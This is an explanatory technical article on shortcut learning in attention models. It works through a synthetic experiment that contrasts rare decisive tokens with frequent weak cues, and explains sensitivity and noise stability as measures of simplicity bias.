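# Shortcut learning in attention models: rare decisive tokens versus frequent weak cues

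## What does it mean for a model to choose between two kinds of cue?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a rule that its designers did not intend and that fails once conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field. In one, a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal marker visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia, making little use of the lungs themselves.

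Text classifiers have the same problem, and text makes it easier to isolate. Some words are strong evidence on their own, while others are weak evidence and become reliable only when many appear together. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests which kind of evidence a very small model learns to use when it is trained on artificial data in which both kinds predict the label equally well. The paper finds that the model learns whichever rule has the lower sensitivity, meaning that the rule's output changes less often when a single word changes.

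"Choose" is shorthand for the result of training. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights step by step until its predictions fit the examples, and the final weights implement a rule that uses one kind of cue, the other, or a blend of both.

### Tokens and attention

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Many common words are a single token, while many uncommon ones are split into several. For example, the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, show "undoubtedly" as one token and "bestest" as more than one. Tokens can be counted by position or by type, where a type is a distinct entry in the vocabulary. In "good cast, good music", the word "good" fills two positions but is one type.

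A binary text classifier takes such a sequence and returns one of two labels, say favourable and unfavourable, which Vasudeva and colleagues write as +1 and −1. Their model computes a single number from the text, and the sign of that number is the prediction.

The attention layer matters most here. It is the central component of the transformer, the standard architecture for large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines attention as a weighted sum, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain the computation step by step in *Speech and Language Processing*. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. The layer multiplies that vector by three matrices, which are adjusted during training, to get three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the token when the layer is computing that token's output. The key represents the token when the layer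 compares it with a query, and the value is what the token contributes to the weighted sum.

Take the four tokens "slow but utterly superb", and compute the output at the last position. The layer forms the dot product of that position's query with each of the four keys (it multiplies matching entries and adds them up), which gives four scores. The 2017 design divides every score by the square root of the key's length to keep the numbers manageable; Vasudeva and colleagues leave the division out. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

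weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Finally, the layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products. The scores and values below are invented, and each value is a single number, whereas a real layer uses vectors.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | −1 | −0.11 |
| but | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
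| utterly | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | +1 | +0.81 |
| Total | | 24.80 | 1.00 | | +0.70 |

The output is positive because "superb" outweighs "slow". If all four scores had been equal, every token would have had a weight of 0.25, "slow" and "superb" would have cancelled, and the output would have been zero. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so giving more weight to "superb" leaves less for the other three tokens. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, a two-point higher score gives "superb" more than seven times the weight of "slow".

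Every position has its own query, so four tokens give four outputs. A working transformer repeats this process in many stacked blocks. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual depth at 12 to 96 blocks or more, and the original design ran eight attention computations in parallel in each block. The model in the main experiment has one layer with one attention computation, followed by a linear step that multiplies the outputs by learned weights and adds the results to get the final number.

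### One film review, two rules

Suppose a website publishes film reviews, each with a verdict, and one of them reads: "A masterpiece. The opening is slow and the film is long, but the cast is warm, the jokes are funny, the music is pleasant and the ending is neat." Suppose also that every favourable review contains "masterpiece", every unfavourable one contains "travesty", and no review contains both.

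"Masterpiece" is then a decisive token: it appears with only one label, so a single occurrence is enough to determine the label. Vasudeva and colleagues call these "sparse tokens". "Warm" and "slow" are frequent tokens. They belong to a large set of words that appear in both kinds of review, but each appears somewhat more often in one kind. Each word is weak evidence on its own, but together they are strong evidence. In this review, the mildly positive words outnumber the mildly negative ones four to two.

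A model can get the verdict right in two ways. The decisive-token predictor reads "masterpiece" or "travesty" and ignores the rest. The frequent-token predictor ignores those two words and takes a majority vote of the mild ones. A single attention layer has the means for either. If "masterpiece" receives a much higher score than everything else, the output is more or less the value of "masterpiece". If instead the mild words all receive about the same score, with values of +1 and −1, the output is their average, and the sign of an average like that is the result of the vote. (There are mixed arrangements too. A layer could spread its attention evenly and still follow "masterpiece", provided that word's value were large enough to outweigh the others.)

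The two predictors give the same answers on the website's own reviews. If "masterpiece" is replaced with "travesty" and every other word stays the same, only the decisive-token predictor reverses its prediction. Vasudeva and colleagues test their trained model with this kind of swap.

### Why the training data leave the rule open

Let d be +1 if the review contains "masterpiece" and −1 if it contains "travesty". Let f be +1 if the mild words lean positive and −1 if they lean negative. Suppose a model computes a·d + b·f and predicts the sign of the result, where a and b are weights fixed by training. In every training review, d and f agree with each other and with the label, so the model is right on all of them whenever a + b is greater than zero. The weights a = 1, b = 0 meet this condition, as do a = 0, b = 1 and infinitely many mixtures. If a review contains "masterpiece" among mostly negative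 words, d is +1 and f is −1, so the output is a − b and the prediction depends on which weight is larger. The training reviews contain no information about which is larger, and adding more reviews of the same kind would not provide any.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and make the same comparison with equations that have too many unknowns. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training.

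Held-out data are the usual check on a model, but they can't show which cue it has learned when several cues work equally well in both the training and the test data. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a plain three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other places, because it had learned location. A human would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended cue. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on new data of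 the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ from them in some systematic way.

Some shortcuts arise without a tie between cues. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show. If so, the most accurate possible rule for those photographs has to use the ink, and training on them favours the shortcut. In the film-review case, the data favour neither cue, so the model's choice must depend on something else, such as its architecture, the training algorithm or the random starting weights. Machine-learning researchers call a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others an inductive bias.

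Such ties, or at least approximate ones, seem to matter outside toy problems too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and in the order of the training examples. Their accuracies on held-out sentences from the same collection were all between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on sentences that test knowledge of grammar, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracies ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which studies the same 100 models, the relatively successful ones used syntax, while the others used something close to a bag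 of words, which ignores word order. The tie was not perfect, since any two copies disagreed on about 7% of the ordinary held-out examples, but the results on those examples showed almost no sign of the gap.

Not every type of model varies this much with the random seed. McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 100 copies of each of six network types learned from artificial data that fitted two rules. Some types consistently learned the same rule, while others varied considerably between runs. So an architecture can consistently favor one rule, and an experiment can test whether an attention layer does.

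Whether either predictor is a shortcut depends on what the designer wants and on what changes later. The word "masterpiece" fairly summarizes a critic's opinion. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that treated "Spielberg" as if it did too. When a reviewer praised Spielberg as a storyteller but said that this time the film did not work, the model predicted a positive review. The name had occurred mostly in positive reviews during training. Wang and colleagues call a token genuine if it causally affects the label and spurious if it merely accompanies it. One of their tests replaces a suspect word with a near-synonym. In a complaint about a container that let bread go stale, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive, which is hard to justify on any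 sensible reading of the review.

### Three meanings of "rare"

"Rare" has three meanings when we contrast rare decisive tokens with common mild words, and a token can be rare in one sense but not in another.

A token can be rare within an input, meaning that it fills few of the positions. "Masterpiece" fills one position in the review above, but a rare token can appear more than once. In a review that Vasudeva and colleagues use as an illustration, "awful" occurs three times.

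A kind of token can also be rare in the vocabulary, meaning that it includes few distinct types. The imaginary website has two decisive words and dozens of mild ones. In the main experiment, each label has one decisive type, compared with sixteen or twenty frequent types.

A token can also be rare in the training set, meaning that few examples contain it. This kind of rarity limits how much a model can learn about the token. A word that occurs in only one review has appeared with only one label, but that doesn't show that the word predicts the label. When Wang and colleagues ranked tokens by their importance to a classifier, some tokens that occurred only a few times received very high scores by chance, so they subtracted a penalty that grows as a token's count falls. A token that is rare in this way also cannot produce a tie. A rule based on a word found in 1% of reviews has no information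 about the other 99%, so a majority vote of the mild words would easily beat it.

In the main experiment, decisive tokens are rare within each input and in the vocabulary, but not across examples, since every training input contains at least one. The two labels are equally likely and each has one decisive token type, so each type appears in half of all inputs. Each "frequent" token appears in fewer inputs, occurring on average about 0.16 times per input in one main version of the dataset and 0.43 times in the other. The "frequent" tokens are frequent only as a group, and the two decisive types appear in the most training examples. A preference for or against decisive tokens in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats words that appear in only a few reviews.

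## How can both predictors be made equally accurate?

In real reviews, one decisive word and many weak cues would rarely be exactly equally accurate predictors, so Vasudeva and colleagues generate artificial inputs. They pick a label first and then fill the input with tokens in fixed proportions. Because the proportions never vary, each predictor is right on every input.

### The vocabulary and the sampling rule

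The vocabulary contains M token types, e1 to eM. Each enters the model as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0s everywhere else, so all types are equally different from one another and the model has no prior information about what any of them means.

Each label has exactly one decisive type. In the film reviews, these are "masterpiece" (e1) and "travesty" (e2). The next 2m types are the frequent ones. Odd-numbered types (e3, e5 and so on), like "warm", favour the label +1, and even-numbered types (e4, e6 and so on), like "slow", favour −1. The remaining types, like "the", are irrelevant and appear equally often with both labels.

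Four more numbers fix the make-up of an input. T is its length, n_s is the number of decisive tokens in it (s for "sparse"), and n_f is the number of frequent tokens. The last, n_d, is the intended vote lead: how many more frequent tokens should favour the correct label than the wrong one. The procedure for one input has four steps:

1. Pick the label, +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. Calculate (n_f + n_d)/2 and round down. Draw that many frequent tokens at random from the m types that favour the label, and draw the rest of the n_f from the m types that favour the other label.
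3. Add n_s copies of the label's decisive token.
4. Fill the remaining T − n_f − n_s positions with random irrelevant tokens.

The formula in step 2 follows from the definition of the lead. If k frequent tokens favour the label and n_f − k oppose it, the lead is 2k − n_f, and setting this equal to n_d gives k = (n_f + n_d)/2. This is a whole number only when n_f and n_d are both odd or both even. Otherwise k is rounded down, which reduces the lead by one. In one of the paper's additional settings, n_f is 32 and n_d is 7, so k is 19.5 before rounding. The frequent tokens therefore split 19 to 13, giving a lead of 6 instead of 7.

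With an intended lead of 1 and an even n_f, the same rounding would split n_f exactly in half, so the frequent tokens would contain no information about the label. All the settings with n_d = 1 use an odd n_f, which avoids this problem.

### One input from each main setting

Vasudeva and colleagues focus on two settings of (n_s, n_f, n_d, m), which are (3, 5, 1, 16) and (1, 17, 7, 20). Inputs are 50 tokens long in both. The frequent tokens split 3 to 2 in the first (the "3–2 setting") and 12 to 5 in the second (the "12–5 setting"). The table shows an invented input for each, both with the label +1, and leaves out the order of the tokens.

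| | 3–2 setting | 12–5 setting |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive tokens | e1, e1, e1 | e1 |
| Frequent tokens favouring +1 | e5, e17, e29 | e3, e7, e9, e13, e15, e19, e23, e27, e31, e33, e37, e41 |
| Frequent tokens favouring −1 | e8, e20 | e6, e12, e18, e28, e40 |
| Irrelevant tokens | 42, all from e35 upwards | 32, all from e43 upwards |
| Lead among decisive tokens | 3 | 1 |
| Lead among frequent tokens | 1 | 7 |

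The decisive-token predictor detects e1 in both inputs and outputs +1. The frequent-token predictor counts 3 against 2, or 12 against 5, and also outputs +1. Another input with the same label would contain different frequent types but have the same split, and for the label −1 the odd and even types swap roles. Both predictors are therefore always correct on data of this kind.

A single frequent token, by contrast, is poor evidence. In a 3–2 input, guessing the label favoured by just one of the five frequent tokens would be right 60% of the time. In the 12–5 setting, it would be right 12/17 of the time, or about 71%.

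The majority vote is always correct because the split between frequent tokens is fixed. If each frequent token in a 3–2 input instead had an independent 60% chance of favouring the correct label, a majority vote of the five would be right only about 68% of the time. Even seventeen independent tokens, each with a 71% chance, would reach only about 96%. The decisive token would then be the better cue in both settings, and a model that learned to follow it would only be fitting the data.

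The paper's appendix has four further settings, one of which departs from the intended contrast. In that setting, n_f = 7 and n_d = 7, so all seven frequent tokens favour the correct label. Each frequent type then occurs with only one label, which makes it decisive in the sense used here. The setting therefore compares one decisive type per label with ten others that are just as conclusive. The 12–5 setting is the more useful test because some of its frequent tokens favour the correct label and others oppose it.

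### How often each token occurs

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that the model sees each token equally often. With 1,000 training inputs, about 500 for each label, the sampling rule gives these average counts:

| Average number of occurrences | 3–2 setting | 12–5 setting |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive type, per input with its label | 3 | 1 |
| One frequent type, per input with the label it favours | 0.19 | 0.6 |
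| One frequent type, per input with the other label | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| One decisive type, in the whole training set | 1,500 | 500 |
| One frequent type, in the whole training set | 156 | 425 |

In the 3–2 setting, a decisive type appears almost ten times as often as the average frequent type, but the margin is much smaller in the 12–5 setting. As a group, frequent tokens fill more positions than decisive tokens in both settings, with 5,000 compared to 3,000 in the 3–2 setting and 17,000 compared to 1,000 in the 12–5 setting.

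The predictors also differ in how precisely a model has to learn them. To follow the decisive tokens, it needs the right sign for two types. To follow the frequent tokens in the 3–2 setting, it needs the right sign for 32 types and weights of similar size, since two tokens with large weights can outweigh three with small ones. A correct answer is guaranteed if the largest weight is less than 1.5 times the smallest. The 12–5 setting has 40 frequent types, but the largest weight can be up to 2.4 times the smallest. The two rules are therefore equally accurate but not equally easy to learn, so a model's preference could reflect either the rules themselves or how easy they are to learn.

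### The model and its training

Vasudeva and colleagues write their one-layer model, which has a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values), as one formula:

output = ⟨U, softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V⟩

X is a table with one row per token, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. The attention output has one row per position, and U contains the weights of the final linear step. The angle brackets mean that the model multiplies each entry of the attention output by the matching entry of U and adds everything up. (The paper describes U as a square matrix, but the formula only works if U has the same shape as the attention output.)

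Nothing in the formula encodes word order, so the attention between two tokens depends only on their types.

The model doesn't need selective attention to use either predictor. Suppose all the scores are zero, so each of the 50 tokens gets a weight of 1/50. If the odd frequent types have the value +1, the even ones −1 and everything else 0, the attention output for an input labelled +1 is the number of odd frequent tokens minus the number of even ones, divided by 50. That is 0.02 in the 3–2 setting and 0.14 in the 12–5 setting. If instead e1 has the value +1, e2 has −1 and everything else has 0, the outputs in those settings are 0.06 and 0.02. All four outputs are positive, which matches the label.

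Training starts close to this evenly spread attention. All the weights begin as small random numbers, so the initial scores are nearly zero and the attention weights are nearly equal. The values and output weights are also small and random, so the untrained model has no systematic bias toward either kind of token.

Vasudeva and colleagues then train the model on 1,000 inputs and test it on 500 new ones. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates from a small batch of examples how each weight should change to reduce the error, then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. With batches of 100, one pass through the training set takes ten steps. They ran the experiments on Google Colab, an online notebook service, which suggests the experiments were small. Their description of the training leaves out the learning rate, the vocabulary size M and the number of random starts,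 though they have published their code.

### The flipped-token test

Both predictors would score 100% on ordinary test inputs, so the researchers also build test inputs where the predictors disagree. They change only step 3 of the sampling rule, adding decisive tokens for the wrong label. The 3–2 input in the table above would contain e2 three times instead of e1, while its five frequent tokens would still favour +1 by 3 to 2.

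The test counts +1, the label that the frequent tokens favour, as the correct answer. A model that follows the frequent tokens therefore scores 100%, and one that follows the decisive tokens scores 0%. A score of 0% shows that the model has learned to track the decisive tokens consistently, because random guessing would score about 50%. A score near 50% would mean that neither kind of token reliably determines the prediction. The choice of correct answer is only a convention, and the two results would be swapped if the researchers had scored the test by the decisive tokens.

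A score of 0% or 100% shows which cue wins when the two conflict, but the model may still be using the other one. Suppose a rule counts every informative token equally, whether decisive or frequent. On a flipped 3–2 input labelled +1, three frequent tokens favour +1, while two frequent and three decisive tokens favour −1. The count is 3 to 5, so the rule scores 0% on such inputs. On a flipped 12–5 input the count is 12 to 6, and the rule scores 100%. The rule uses both kinds of token in both settings, yet it scores the same as a pure decisive-token predictor in the 3–2 setting and a pure frequent-token predictor in the 12–5 setting.

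Vasudeva and colleagues therefore also look inside the model. They add up the attention weights that go to each kind of token and measure how each type pushes the output. Multiplying U by the transpose of W_V gives every token type a number at each position, which is positive if the type pushes the prediction towards +1 and negative if it pushes towards −1. The researchers use cosine similarity to compare these numbers with two ideal patterns. Cosine similarity is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the two are unrelated. The decisive pattern has +1 for e1, −1 for e2 and 0 elsewhere. The frequent pattern has +1 for the odd frequent types, −1 for the even ones and 0 elsewhere.

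This second measure can detect the equal-count rule in only one of the two settings. In the 3–2 setting, the rule's similarity to the decisive pattern is 0.24, because it also gives weight to 32 frequent types, so a measured value near 1 would rule it out. In the 12–5 setting, the rule's similarity to the frequent pattern is 0.98, because only two of its 42 non-zero weights are on decisive types. A value near 1 there could therefore come from a model that still gives e1 and e2 as much weight as any other informative token. A finer check would flip the single decisive token and record how far the output moves, even when the output's sign stays the same.

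## How does sensitivity tell the two predictors apart?

Both predictors give the right answer on every training input, but they differ in sensitivity, which measures how easily the answer changes when one token changes. The measure comes from the study of functions of bits, where the arithmetic is simplest.

### Sensitivity for strings of bits

A Boolean function takes a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and returns +1 or −1. Its sensitivity at one string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. The mean over all 2^d strings is the function's average sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues divide this average by d to compare strings of different lengths. The result is the probability that flipping one random bit of a random string changes the output.

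Parity returns +1 if the string has an even number of −1s and −1 otherwise. Flipping any bit changes the output, so parity has an average sensitivity of d, or 1 after dividing by d. A one-bit rule copies one particular bit, so only flipping that bit changes the output. Its average sensitivity is 1, or 1/d after the division. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) breaks the total down by bit. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output, and the influences add up to the average sensitivity. In a one-bit rule, the copied bit has influence 1 and all the others have influence 0.

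The sensitivity of a majority vote depends on the string. With five bits, no single flip can overturn a vote of 5–0 or 4–1, but flipping any of the three majority bits overturns a 3–2 vote. Of the 32 possible strings, 20 split 3–2, so the average sensitivity is 3 × 20/32 = 1.875.

| Rule on five bits | Average sensitivity | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always return +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 0.2 |
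| Majority | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| Parity | 5 | 1 |

The relative gap in sensitivity between the one-bit rule and the majority widens on longer strings. According to *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017), each bit's influence in a majority of d bits is of order 1/√d, while the average influence in a one-bit rule is 1/d. With 101 bits, the values are about 0.08 for the majority and 0.01 for the one-bit rule. No rule that returns both answers equally often has a lower average sensitivity than a one-bit rule. On random bits, then, a preference for low sensitivity would be hard to distinguish from a preference for reading as few inputs as possible. Vasudeva and colleagues designed their artificial data to separate these two preferences.

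An average can also hide large differences between strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the whole distribution of sensitivity values, called the sensitivity profile. The five-bit majority has a sensitivity of 0 on 12 of its 32 strings, while parity is highly sensitive on all of them. The artificial data avoids this problem because all inputs in a setting have the same make-up, so an ideal predictor is equally sensitive on each.

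### Replacing one token

The version for tokens follows the same plan. Take an input of T tokens, replace the first token with a random one, and check whether the sign of the model's output has changed. Put the original token back and repeat with the second token, then the third, and so on to the end. Sensitivity is the expected number of changes divided by T, averaged over the inputs:

sensitivity = (1/T) × expected number of positions where replacing the token changes the sign of the output

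For the artificial data, Vasudeva and colleagues draw the replacement uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so it is occasionally the same token as before.

Whether a replacement can change the prediction depends on the vote lead. Each token adds 1 to the lead, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged. A single replacement can therefore lower the lead by at most 2, which happens when a token that opposes the correct label replaces one that favours it. A lead of 3 or more stays at 1 or above, so a predictor with such a lead has a sensitivity of exactly 0.

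In each main setting, one predictor has such a lead and the other has a lead of 1. Vasudeva and colleagues publish these sensitivities for models that use only one kind of token:

| Setting | Decisive-token predictor | Frequent-token predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 setting | 0 (lead of 3) | 0.2878 (lead of 1) |
| 12–5 setting | 0.0339 (lead of 1) | 0 (lead of 7) |

The predictor that uses fewer tokens is less sensitive in the 3–2 setting and more sensitive in the 12–5 setting. A model that always favors decisive tokens should therefore behave differently from one that favors low sensitivity.

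### Where 0.2878 comes from

The short count below reproduces the published value for the frequent-token predictor in the 3–2 setting. The input has 50 tokens, and the vocabulary is assumed to have 59 types. Sixteen types favour the correct label, 16 oppose it, and the other 27 (the two decisive types and 25 irrelevant ones) do not affect the frequent tokens' vote.

The vote stands at 3 to 2. It can lose its lead in two ways:

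- The replacement removes one of the three favouring tokens. This position comes up with probability 3/50, and the lead disappears unless the new token is also a favouring one, which leaves 43 of the 59 types.
- The replacement puts an opposing token in one of the 45 positions that had no effect on the vote. This has a probability of 45/50 for the position and 16/59 for the new token.

Replacing one of the two opposing tokens can only help the correct label or leave the vote as it was. The total is

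(3/50)(43/59) + (45/50)(16/59) = 0.0437 + 0.2441 = 0.2878

The paper doesn't state the vocabulary size, so 59 is an inference from this match. It is a fairly secure one. For a vocabulary of M types the same count simplifies to 0.06 + 13.44/M, and only M = 59 gives 0.2878 after rounding. The same M also reproduces the values for two additional settings in the paper's appendix, both of which have a lead of 1:

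| n_f and m | Split | Favouring token lost | Opposing token added | Total | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 2–1 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.1315 | 0.1315 |
| 5 and 16 | 3–2 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.2878 | 0.2878 |
| 7 and 28 | 4–3 | 0.042 | 0.408 | 0.4502 | 0.4502 |

The match for the decisive-token predictor is less exact. With a single decisive token, a replacement can change the prediction by removing that token or by adding the decisive token of the other label. With 59 types, this gives (1/50)(58/59) + (49/50)(1/59) = 0.0363, but the published value is 0.0339 in all three settings with n_s = 1. A vocabulary of 69 types would produce 0.0339, but one of those settings has 72 frequent types alone, so no single vocabulary size fits all three under this count. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect which predictor is less sensitive.

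The count also includes ties as changes. This follows from the formula if the sign of 0 is 0, which differs from both +1 and −1. The choice has a large effect because most of the damaging replacements in the 3–2 setting produce a tie. Only swapping a favouring token for an opposing one reverses the vote, which happens with probability (3/50)(16/59), or about 0.016. A trained model hardly ever outputs exactly 0, since small differences between its weights would break the tie. If half of the ties went each way, the sensitivity would be about 0.15.

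### The choice of replacement

About 85% of the 0.2878 comes from putting opposing frequent tokens into positions that had no effect on the vote. The sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how many opposing token types the vocabulary contains. In the table above, it more than triples as that number rises from 6 to 28, even though the lead is always 1.

If the replacement were always an irrelevant token, the frequent-token predictor in the 3–2 setting would lose its lead only when the replacement hit one of the three favouring tokens. Its sensitivity would then be 3/50 = 0.06, and the decisive-token predictor's sensitivity in the 12–5 setting would be 1/50 = 0.02. The frequent-token predictor would still be more sensitive, but by a factor of 3 rather than the factor of about 8.5 in the published figures.

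Within each of the two settings, no choice of replacement can reverse the order, because a lead of 3 or 7 survives any single replacement. The order can reverse when both leads are small. For example, if an input has one decisive token and a 3–2 split among the frequent tokens, both predictors have a lead of 1. With irrelevant replacements, the decisive-token predictor is less sensitive, at 0.02 against 0.06. If the replacement were always the decisive token of the other label, the decisive-token predictor would lose its lead every time and have a sensitivity of 1, while the frequent-token predictor would stay at 0.06. A claim that a model prefers the less sensitive rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which input changes are counted.

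Choosing replacement words is harder in natural language because they have to fit the context. In "the music is pleasant", "dull" could replace "pleasant", but "of" could not. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) therefore defines sensitivity in a way that accounts for which completions the surrounding words allow. It also uses block sensitivity, which groups positions into blocks, changes all the words in a block together and takes the grouping that gives the highest total. A phrase can then count as one unit, and splitting words into smaller tokens can't lower the result.

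### Noise instead of replacement

Vasudeva and colleagues use random replacement only for the artificial data, where every token type is equally far from every other. Real tokens aren't spaced so evenly. In a language model, the embedding (starting vector) of "pleasant" is probably much closer to that of "agreeable" than to that of "carburettor". In an image model, where tokens are square patches of pixels, a patch of sky resembles another patch of sky more than it resembles a patch of fur. Flipping a bit is the smallest possible change to a string, and a good counterpart for real data should also be a local change, but a random replacement could be far from the original token.

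They therefore keep the token and add noise to each entry of its vector, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². They again record whether the prediction changes. The variance controls how far the noise moves the vector from the original.

The noise in their main language experiments isn't small, however. They first normalise the embeddings, which ordinarily gives the entries of each vector a variance of about 1, and then add noise with a variance of 15. The noise is thus nearly four times as large as the typical entry, and the correlation between the old and new vectors is only about 0.25, so adding it is closer to replacing the vector than to changing it slightly. They also repeat the measurement with a variance of 4 and report the same trends, although that noise is still twice the size of a typical entry.

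Measured sensitivity also depends on whether the noise affects one token or all of them. The appendix compares a convolutional network and a transformer, both trained to classify the same small photographs. With noise in one patch at a time, the convolutional network's sensitivity is 0.0827 and the transformer's is 0.0050, a ratio of about 17. With weaker noise spread over the whole image, the sensitivities are 0.0172 and 0.0082, a ratio of about 2. The researchers therefore prefer noise in single patches, because it separates transformers from other architectures more clearly. However, the size of the gap partly reflects this choice of measure.

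A different definition of sensitivity can reverse the ranking. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (2024) measures how far a layer's output moves when one word changes, using layers with random, untrained weights. Changing one word has a negligible effect on a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input through fixed weights, but it can have a large effect on an attention layer however long the text is. By this measure attention is more sensitive, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues find trained transformers less sensitive than fully connected networks. The results are compatible because an output can move a long way without changing sign, and a layer that can react strongly to one word may seldom do so after training.

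### Noise on every token at once

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity is the wrong measure of simplicity for transformers. The first of their two objections is that it has no natural extension from bits to real numbers. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) takes the opposite view and applies the measure to text, and the noise test of Vasudeva and colleagues is also a workable extension. But such extensions lack the theorems that connect sensitivity to other kinds of simplicity when the inputs are bits.

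Their other objection concerns models that depend on only a few inputs. By Friedgut's theorem, a Boolean function with low average sensitivity is close to one that reads only a limited number of its bits, but that number can grow exponentially with the sensitivity. Haris and colleagues tested GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on texts of 256 tokens. They measured each token's influence by how steeply the output changes with the token's embedding. From the theorem they derived a limit of 1,024 tokens with at least a tenth of the total influence each, but they found only 5 to 10.

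The comparison is less damaging than it looks. The influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten inputs that each hold a tenth of it, and a limit of 1,024 rules nothing out for a text of 256 tokens. The influence is still concentrated, and five such tokens hold at least half of it, whereas an equal share would be 0.4% per token. Average sensitivity can't show this because it sums the influences and doesn't measure how they are distributed.

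Their alternative, noise stability, perturbs all inputs together. Let X be a random input with normally distributed entries, and let Z be an independent input of the same kind. The noisy copy and the measure are

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

stability = average of f(X) × f(Y)

The correlation between X and Y is ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, so a lower ρ means more noise. The equivalent for bits is to keep each bit with probability ρ and otherwise redraw it at random. If f returns only +1 or −1, the stability is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that f(X) and f(Y) differ.

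For the five-bit rules above, with ρ = 0.9, the stability is 0.90 for copying one bit, 0.83 for the majority and 0.59 for parity, the same order as before. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describes the general pattern: noise affects a one-bit rule less than a majority vote, but the majority is the most stable of the rules in which no single bit has a large influence.

Noise on all tokens also leaves the order of the two predictors unchanged in the main settings. Suppose each token independently has a 10% chance of becoming irrelevant, and ties again count as changes. In the 3–2 setting, the decisive-token predictor fails only if all three decisive tokens disappear, which has probability 0.001, while the frequent-token predictor loses its lead with probability about 0.22. In the 12–5 setting, the probabilities are 0.1 for the decisive-token predictor and about 0.00003 for the frequent-token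 predictor. A model that prefers the more stable rule would make the same choices as one that prefers the less sensitive rule, so we can't tell from these two settings which measure better describes the preference.

The mathematical case for noise stability uses the fact that any function of bits equals a weighted sum of products of bits. The number of bits in a product is its degree. If the function's outputs are +1 and −1, the squared weights add up to 1. A one-bit rule has all its weight at degree 1, and parity has all of it at degree d. Noise multiplies the contribution of a degree-j product by ρ^j, so a stable function can't have much weight at high degrees. Average sensitivity gives a similar guarantee. It equals the average degree under the squared weights, so the share of squared weight at degree 15 or more is at most the average sensitivity divided by 15.

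Haris and colleagues calculated both limits for four language models, and noise stability gave the tighter limit for each. For RoBERTa, average sensitivity limits the weight at degree 15 or above to 19%, while noise stability limits it to 2%. The limit falls from 0.3% to 0.05% for GPT-2 and from 4.3% to 1.6% for Gemma. The improvement for BERT is modest, from 4% to 2%.

They also derive the stability of a single attention layer. With random query and key weights and very long token vectors, softmax puts nearly all of the weight at each position on one token. The layer's stability then depends on how often that token still gets nearly all of the weight after noise is added. Their simplified calculation for deep networks was less accurate. It predicted that stability would level off above zero, but in their experiments it fell to zero when the value weights were small. They attribute this to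 outputs that shrink from layer to layer. For functions with real-valued outputs, low stability can therefore mean that the outputs are small rather than that the predictions change easily. Sensitivity avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the output.

The practical results come from adding a stability term to the training objective. At each step, the model processes the original input and a corrupted copy, and the term rewards agreement between the two outputs. The corruption replaces tokens with uniformly random ones. Vasudeva and colleagues avoid this method for real text because the new token may be far from the old one.

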